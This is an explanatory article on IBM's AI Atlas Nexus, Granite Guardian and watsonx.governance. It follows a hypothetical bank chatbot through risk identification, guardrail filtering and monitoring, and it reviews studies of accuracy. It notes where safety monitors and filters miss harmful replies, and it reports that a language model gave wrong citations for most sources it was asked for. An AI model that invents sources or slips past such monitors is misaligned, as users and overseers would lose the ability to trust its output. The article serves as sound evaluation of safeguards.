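A company has to decide which risks to filter for before it can filter a chatbot's messages. The AI Risk Atlas lists 95 risks, and Granite Guardian checks for one risk definition at a time. IBM's open-source toolkit, AI Atlas Nexus, helps companies choose by linking a description of an AI project to risks, tests and controls. IBM also sells watsonx software that does some of the same work and adds hosting, approvals and record-keeping.

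### From a description to a list of risks

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about cards, fees and loans from the bank's own documents. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe the steps the bank would follow:

1. Someone at the bank describes the project in ordinary language and picks one of nine risk taxonomies, such as IBM's, NIST's or MIT's. The bank can also load its own.
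2. Nexus asks a language model which of the taxonomy's risks apply to the project.
3. People at the bank review the model's list.
4. Nexus looks up each risk in a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relationships between them. It returns similar risks from other taxonomies, along with related benchmarks and controls.
5. The bank downloads the results as a file for its managers or developers.

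The model's list of risks depends heavily on the settings. IBM's *Risk identification*, a guide for developers, uses a sample project in which an assistant summarises insurance-style claims and suggests replies for support staff. The first example uses Granite 3.3 and limits the answer to five risks. That makes the review quick, but a bank would be wise to start without a limit, since the limit could leave out an important risk.

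Nexus normally also shows the model worked examples of other projects and their risks. IBM's guide includes one for a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. The example lists 12 risks, including incomplete advice, biased data and five involving a lack of transparency or access, but it omits hallucination and the exposure of personal information. Vejsbjerg and colleagues include data privacy and "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination, among the risks of a very similar chatbot. A model that copies IBM's example could easily miss hallucination, the most dangerous risk of a medical chatbot.

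A company can also identify risks with fixed questions. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, asked five AI risk researchers when to treat each of five Atlas risks as possible. The panel came up with 14 conditions, which the team turned into questionnaires. Their example is a chatbot in a tourist visitor centre. The questionnaire flags prompt injection because strangers can type anything and see the answers. If the model's documentation doesn't say whether anyone screened the training data for abuse, toxic output would also count as possible, since there is no evidence against it.

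The bank's chatbot would trigger the same two flags. The same answers to fixed questions always give the same result, and an auditor can see why. But the questions take a lot of expert work. At the panel's rate, the 77 risks outside the Atlas's non-technical category would need more than 200 conditions. Piorkowski and colleagues call the results "potential" risks, which people still have to assess.

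### Following one risk to a Guardian check

Say the bank's staff keep "toxic output" on their list. In the quickstart guide for Nexus, IBM shows what the graph held on this risk in November 2025, when it contained 556 risks from all its taxonomies:

| Linked entry | Strength of link | What the bank can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: dangerous, violent or hateful content | Close match | 30 recommended actions |
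| NIST: obscene, degrading or abusive content | Close match | 14 recommended actions |
| Credo AI: dangerous or violent content | Related | 3 controls |
| AILuminate (a safety benchmark): violent crimes, sex-related crimes | Related | Definitions of acceptable and unacceptable answers |
| ShieldGemma (Google's classifier): hate speech, harassment, sexual content | Related | A detector for each |
| Granite Guardian: profanity | Related | A definition to use in the filter |

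Few of the links are exact matches. In *Usage Governance Advisor*, a paper on a related IBM system, Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024) explain that the taxonomies differ in focus, structure and level of detail. The researchers therefore record whether one risk is the same as another, similar to it, broader than it or only related to it.

Someone still has to read the definitions. The Atlas's definition of toxic output includes hateful, abusive and profane content, but that risk's only direct link to Guardian is to the profanity check, which doesn't cover racial slurs. Other links look like mistakes. The graph relates AILuminate's "violent crimes" to Guardian's groundedness check and to OWASP's entry on leaks of sensitive information, neither of which has much to do with violence.

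The bank should therefore check for social bias as well as profanity. Before launch, it can test the chatbot with an extension that connects Nexus to ARES, which IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* describes as a way to run robustness tests on systems derived from a use case.

Suppose that after launch, a customer talks the chatbot into drafting a reply that insults people from a particular country. The bank's software sends the customer's message and the draft reply to Guardian with the definition of social bias. If Guardian's score is above the bank's threshold, the software sends the customer a stock apology instead.

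*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that connects most of these steps. Granite 3.2 fills in a questionnaire about the project and proposes risks, and the user corrects them. A Guardian model then monitors prompts and responses for those risks, while another model looks for prompts unrelated to the project. If either finds a problem, the system notifies the user. The prototype's Guardian has 2 billion parameters, which keeps the cost down, but the first Guardian of that size was prone to false alarms.

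### How accurate are the proposed risks?

Vejsbjerg and colleagues report that early informal feedback was positive, but they give no accuracy score for the risks Nexus proposes. IBM's researchers have tested related systems, and the results give some idea of what to expect from Nexus.

Daly and colleagues tested how well Granite 3 8B could fill in a compliance questionnaire from a short project description. They used 42 descriptions written by a language model and compared Granite's answers with human labels.

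| Type of question | No examples | With worked examples | With examples, and the user picks from several suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | Not tested |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

So the model got nearly one in five yes/no questions wrong even with help. One of the questions is whether the context includes personal information. A wrong "no" to that question could keep every privacy risk off the bank's list, and a reviewer who sees only the list may not notice the omission.

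The GAF-Guard prototype did better on a customer-complaints project. It averaged 0.96, but its score fell to 0.87 when it had to perform correctly three times in a row. The test set contained only ten recorded runs, and a language model scored how closely each matched the correct version. Tirupathi and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the system will find every risk, which they consider a particular problem if nobody reviews its output.

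In the most useful test, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026, *LITMUS*) took 200 real failures from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a description of the project before it went wrong. A good system should recognise the risk that later materialised. They also had ChatGPT write 120 pairs of a project and an unrelated risk, such as a system that changes lanes when sensors report a safe gap, paired with unfair discrimination.

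They compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with their own system, LITMUS, which searches the web for evidence for and against each risk. They put every pair to both systems twice, once as a claim that the risk applies and once as a claim that it doesn't.

| System and wording | Real risks missed (of 200) | Unrelated risks flagged (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |
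| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |

The plain model missed almost none of the relevant risks, but it flagged between 27% and 46% of the unrelated ones. Suppose 20 of the Atlas's 95 risks apply to the bank's chatbot. At those rates, the model would list all 20, plus 20 to 34 that don't apply. Nexus prompts the model for a list instead of having it judge one pair at a time, and the bank may use a different model, so the bank's results could be better or worse.

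False alarms are the better kind of mistake in a first draft, because reviewers can cross them out. But if half the list is wrong, reviewers will probably start skimming it.

Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS, unlike gpt-oss-120B, isn't sensitive to how the claim is worded, but their own counts don't really support this. The negative wording cut LITMUS's false alarms by two-thirds but made it miss nearly six times as many real risks. The 0.94 accuracy they report for that wording is also too high, since the counts give 0.89.

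LITMUS does have a clear advantage for a bank that has to justify its decisions, because it retrieves documents that exist. When gpt-oss-120B was asked for sources, it gave the correct title for only a third of the 75 citations that the researchers checked, and got the author, year, venue and link all right in 19%. Real documents can still lead LITMUS to the wrong answer. For one incident, Zillow's closure of its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions, it found research describing very accurate house-price models and rejected the risk as inapplicable. It is also likely to reject a new risk that nobody has written about yet.

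There may be no fully correct list of risks. Tirupathi and colleagues argue that equally well-informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies, because the decision depends partly on which harms they care about. When three experts checked a sample of LITMUS's work, they agreed with one another 87% of the time on whether a scenario fitted the project, but only 62% of the time on whether the evidence supported the risk. The bank's reviewers therefore have to make their own judgments as well as catch the model's mistakes.

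### What is free and what IBM sells

| | Free to download and use | Paid version or service |
|---|---|---|
| Risk catalogue | AI Risk Atlas, AI Atlas Nexus | The same catalogue in watsonx.governance, with questionnaires and approvals |
| Language model | Granite | Hosting on watsonx.ai |
| Filter | Granite Guardian | Hosted Guardian, and guardrails in watsonx |
| Attack testing | ARES | Automated red teaming in Guardium AI Security |
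| Records | Files that the customer makes and stores | Reports, approval histories and audit logs |

IBM releases Nexus, Guardian and most Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows research and commercial use. Nexus works with models on watsonx and with Ollama and vLLM, two free programs for running models on your own machines. The bank could therefore go from project description to working filter without paying IBM or sending it any data.

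The bank would still need hardware and people who know how to use these tools. The Apache licence also disclaims warranties, so the bank would have little claim against IBM if Guardian failed. Paying IBM doesn't necessarily solve that problem, since the protection IBM promised for granite.13b concerned intellectual property.

The simplest paid product is a hosted version of the classifier. Mozilla.ai's *watsonx Guardian* describes a pay-per-use service that IBM runs, with a free Lite plan. The service can mark which part of a message caused the warning. It is proprietary, although anyone can download the models behind it.

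### Guardrails in watsonx.ai

When a customer runs a model on watsonx.ai, a small classifier automatically checks prompts and responses for hate, abuse and profanity, according to IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*. Customers can also switch on a filter for personal information.

Guardian is a third option. It is off by default, and customers set its threshold from 0 to 1. The filter works only in English and only on user input. The input restriction is odd, because IBM lists ungrounded and irrelevant responses among the faults the filter can detect.

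For the bank, Guardian could stop a customer's jailbreak attempt here, and the smaller classifier might catch an insult in the chatbot's reply. But if the chatbot told a customer that a card had no foreign transaction fee when the bank's documents listed one, none of these filters would check the reply against the documents. For that check, the bank would need to run Guardian separately or use watsonx.governance.

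### What watsonx.governance adds

One part of watsonx.governance, IBM's product for overseeing AI projects, filters messages in live applications. According to IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails*, the software can pass a message, block it, or deliver it and flag it for human review later. The organization using the software chooses the thresholds. The bank should think carefully about the flagging option, since a flagged reply reaches the bank's customer before anyone reviews it.

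Ten checks cover safety and three cover answers based on documents, including one that would cover the mistake about the card fee. Eight of the safety checks have nearly the same names as Guardian's risks, so Guardian probably runs at least some of them, but IBM describes the models behind the checks only as "pre-trained". A newer feature, the Guardrail Manager, lets a company define a filter once and reuse it across projects, according to IBM's *watsonxgovernance technical touchpoints* (2026).

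The other part of the product manages paperwork. IBM's *Solution components in Governance console* describes a built-in risk library, based on the Atlas, and a questionnaire that helps a company work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to a project and how strictly. Companies can also register AI systems that staff have set up without permission. According to IBM's *Completing a risk assessment* (2025), staff can assess risks as a project goes through review and approval.

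The console has three risk questionnaires. Cassagnol and Hind say one covers the intended use, another the model, and the third the risks that come from combining the two. Piorkowski and colleagues, including Hind, divide their questionnaires in much the same way. After identifying the risks, the company estimates how serious each one is before and after applying its controls. It can also run tests to compare models, including ones from other suppliers, and save the results as a PDF.

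If a regulator asks the bank why it thought its chatbot was safe enough to launch, the console could show who approved it, which risks they considered and what they did about them. That is worth paying for, especially at a bank with dozens of AI projects. But the records depend on the accuracy of the checks, so if Guardian misses a harmful reply, the audit log will show that the reply passed.

In Daly and colleagues' earlier system, a score could lose important information before it reached a manager. The system converted each benchmark result to 1, 0 or −1 for a model above, near or below the average of some reference models, then combined these numbers using weights set by the customer. A model could do badly against jailbreaks and still get a good total. If most models are easy to jailbreak, an above-average model may be too.

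### Guardium, which is not Guardian

IBM also sells Guardium AI Security, a product whose name is easily confused with Granite Guardian. It looks for AI systems in a company's cloud accounts and code, and can start a review in watsonx.governance when it finds one. IBM says the two products together help customers check their compliance with 12 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, and that Guardium now includes automated red teaming. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Guardium tests customers' models against "behavioral policies" and matches the problems it finds to guidance from OWASP, NIST and the US research organisation MITRE.

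Those reviews take place in watsonx.governance, which includes the AI Risk Atlas. It's unclear whether Guardium's attacks come from ARES or whether Guardium uses Granite Guardian. A good result in Guardium doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot would also do well in the ARES tests that IBM runs on Granite.

### What the ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Among other things, the organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide how to deal with them, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. IBM's certificate means an outside auditor found that its management of Granite met these requirements.

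For example, an auditor might ask what happens when someone reports a jailbreak. IBM should be able to show who is responsible, what they have to do, and records that they did it. The auditor doesn't have to try any jailbreaks, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for them. A certified company can still release a model that some techniques jailbreak easily, as outside tests of Granite 4.1 showed.

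The certificate also applies to IBM, not its customers. The bank writes its own system prompt, chooses its own documents and decides when to switch Guardian on. If it wants a certificate for how it manages these choices, it needs its own audit. IBM's software can help organise the evidence, which is one reason a company that sells governance tools would want to be certified itself.

### Does IBM mark its own homework?

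IBM gives public-spirited reasons for releasing these tools. Bagehorn and colleagues say researchers were publishing risk taxonomies, benchmarks and datasets with few connections between them, so companies that had sorted their records under one taxonomy found it hard to switch to another. Bagehorn and colleagues want other people to add risks, links and tests to the graph, and hope to make AI governance easier to start.

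These reasons are convincing, since 556 risks are too many for one team to link and keep up to date. Openness is also good for business, because IBM can use outside contributions in the products it sells, and a bank that starts with the free catalogue will find the same one in watsonx.governance. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report that IBM tried Nexus in one of its flagship products and found strong customer interest.

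IBM therefore defines the risks, sells products meant to address them and reports how well those products work. Ideally, different organisations would do these three jobs, and there are reasons to worry about IBM doing each one.

A seller of governance software benefits if customers see a lot of risks. The language models in these tools tend to identify too many, although gpt-oss-120B, which IBM didn't make, does the same. In both the free and paid tools, customers can protect themselves by choosing another taxonomy or adding their own risks. IBM deserves credit for including ShieldGemma, a direct competitor to Guardian, in the graph. In the November 2025 data, the ShieldGemma entries linked to toxic output had detectors attached, while Guardian's profanity entry did not.

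The remedy has a weakness if IBM's models handle every step. In GAF-Guard, a Granite model proposes the risks and a Guardian model, also built on Granite, looks for them. If the first model misses a risk and the reviewer doesn't notice, the Guardian model won't look for it. The bank could reduce this danger by getting a second list of risks from another company's model.

Because anyone can download Guardian, Young and Kang and colleagues could test it and find weaknesses that IBM's own scores didn't show. Open release helps less in checking IBM's 0.03% jailbreak rate, because the announcement doesn't describe the test well enough for anyone to repeat it.

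The hosted version of Guardian is harder to check than the downloadable one. A customer can send it test messages, but IBM runs the model and could change it, so earlier results may no longer apply. Mozilla.ai lists no benchmark results for the hosted version. A bank that needs stable, repeatable evidence may be better off running a fixed version itself.

There is some evidence that people use these tools, but little about what they achieve with them. IBM's *Concepts* says that many of its business customers have used the Atlas to think about their risks, but it doesn't name any. The online demonstration of Nexus had received more than 5,700 visits when Vejsbjerg and colleagues wrote their paper, which suggests curiosity more than regular use. Nemko Digital, a consultancy, says it starts client projects with the Atlas and then estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk, neither of which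 the Atlas provides. Nemko sells this service, so it isn't a neutral source. The OECD also lists *Risk Atlas Nexus* in a public catalogue of AI tools, but a listing there is not an endorsement, and the entry mostly repeats IBM's own description.

Independent criticism of Nexus is also scarce. The most damaging results about letting a language model choose the risks come from IBM's own researchers, who published them while promoting an alternative. It would help if someone outside IBM ran Nexus on a set of real projects, had several experts independently list each project's risks, and counted the ones Nexus missed. This wouldn't require IBM's permission, because the code is free.
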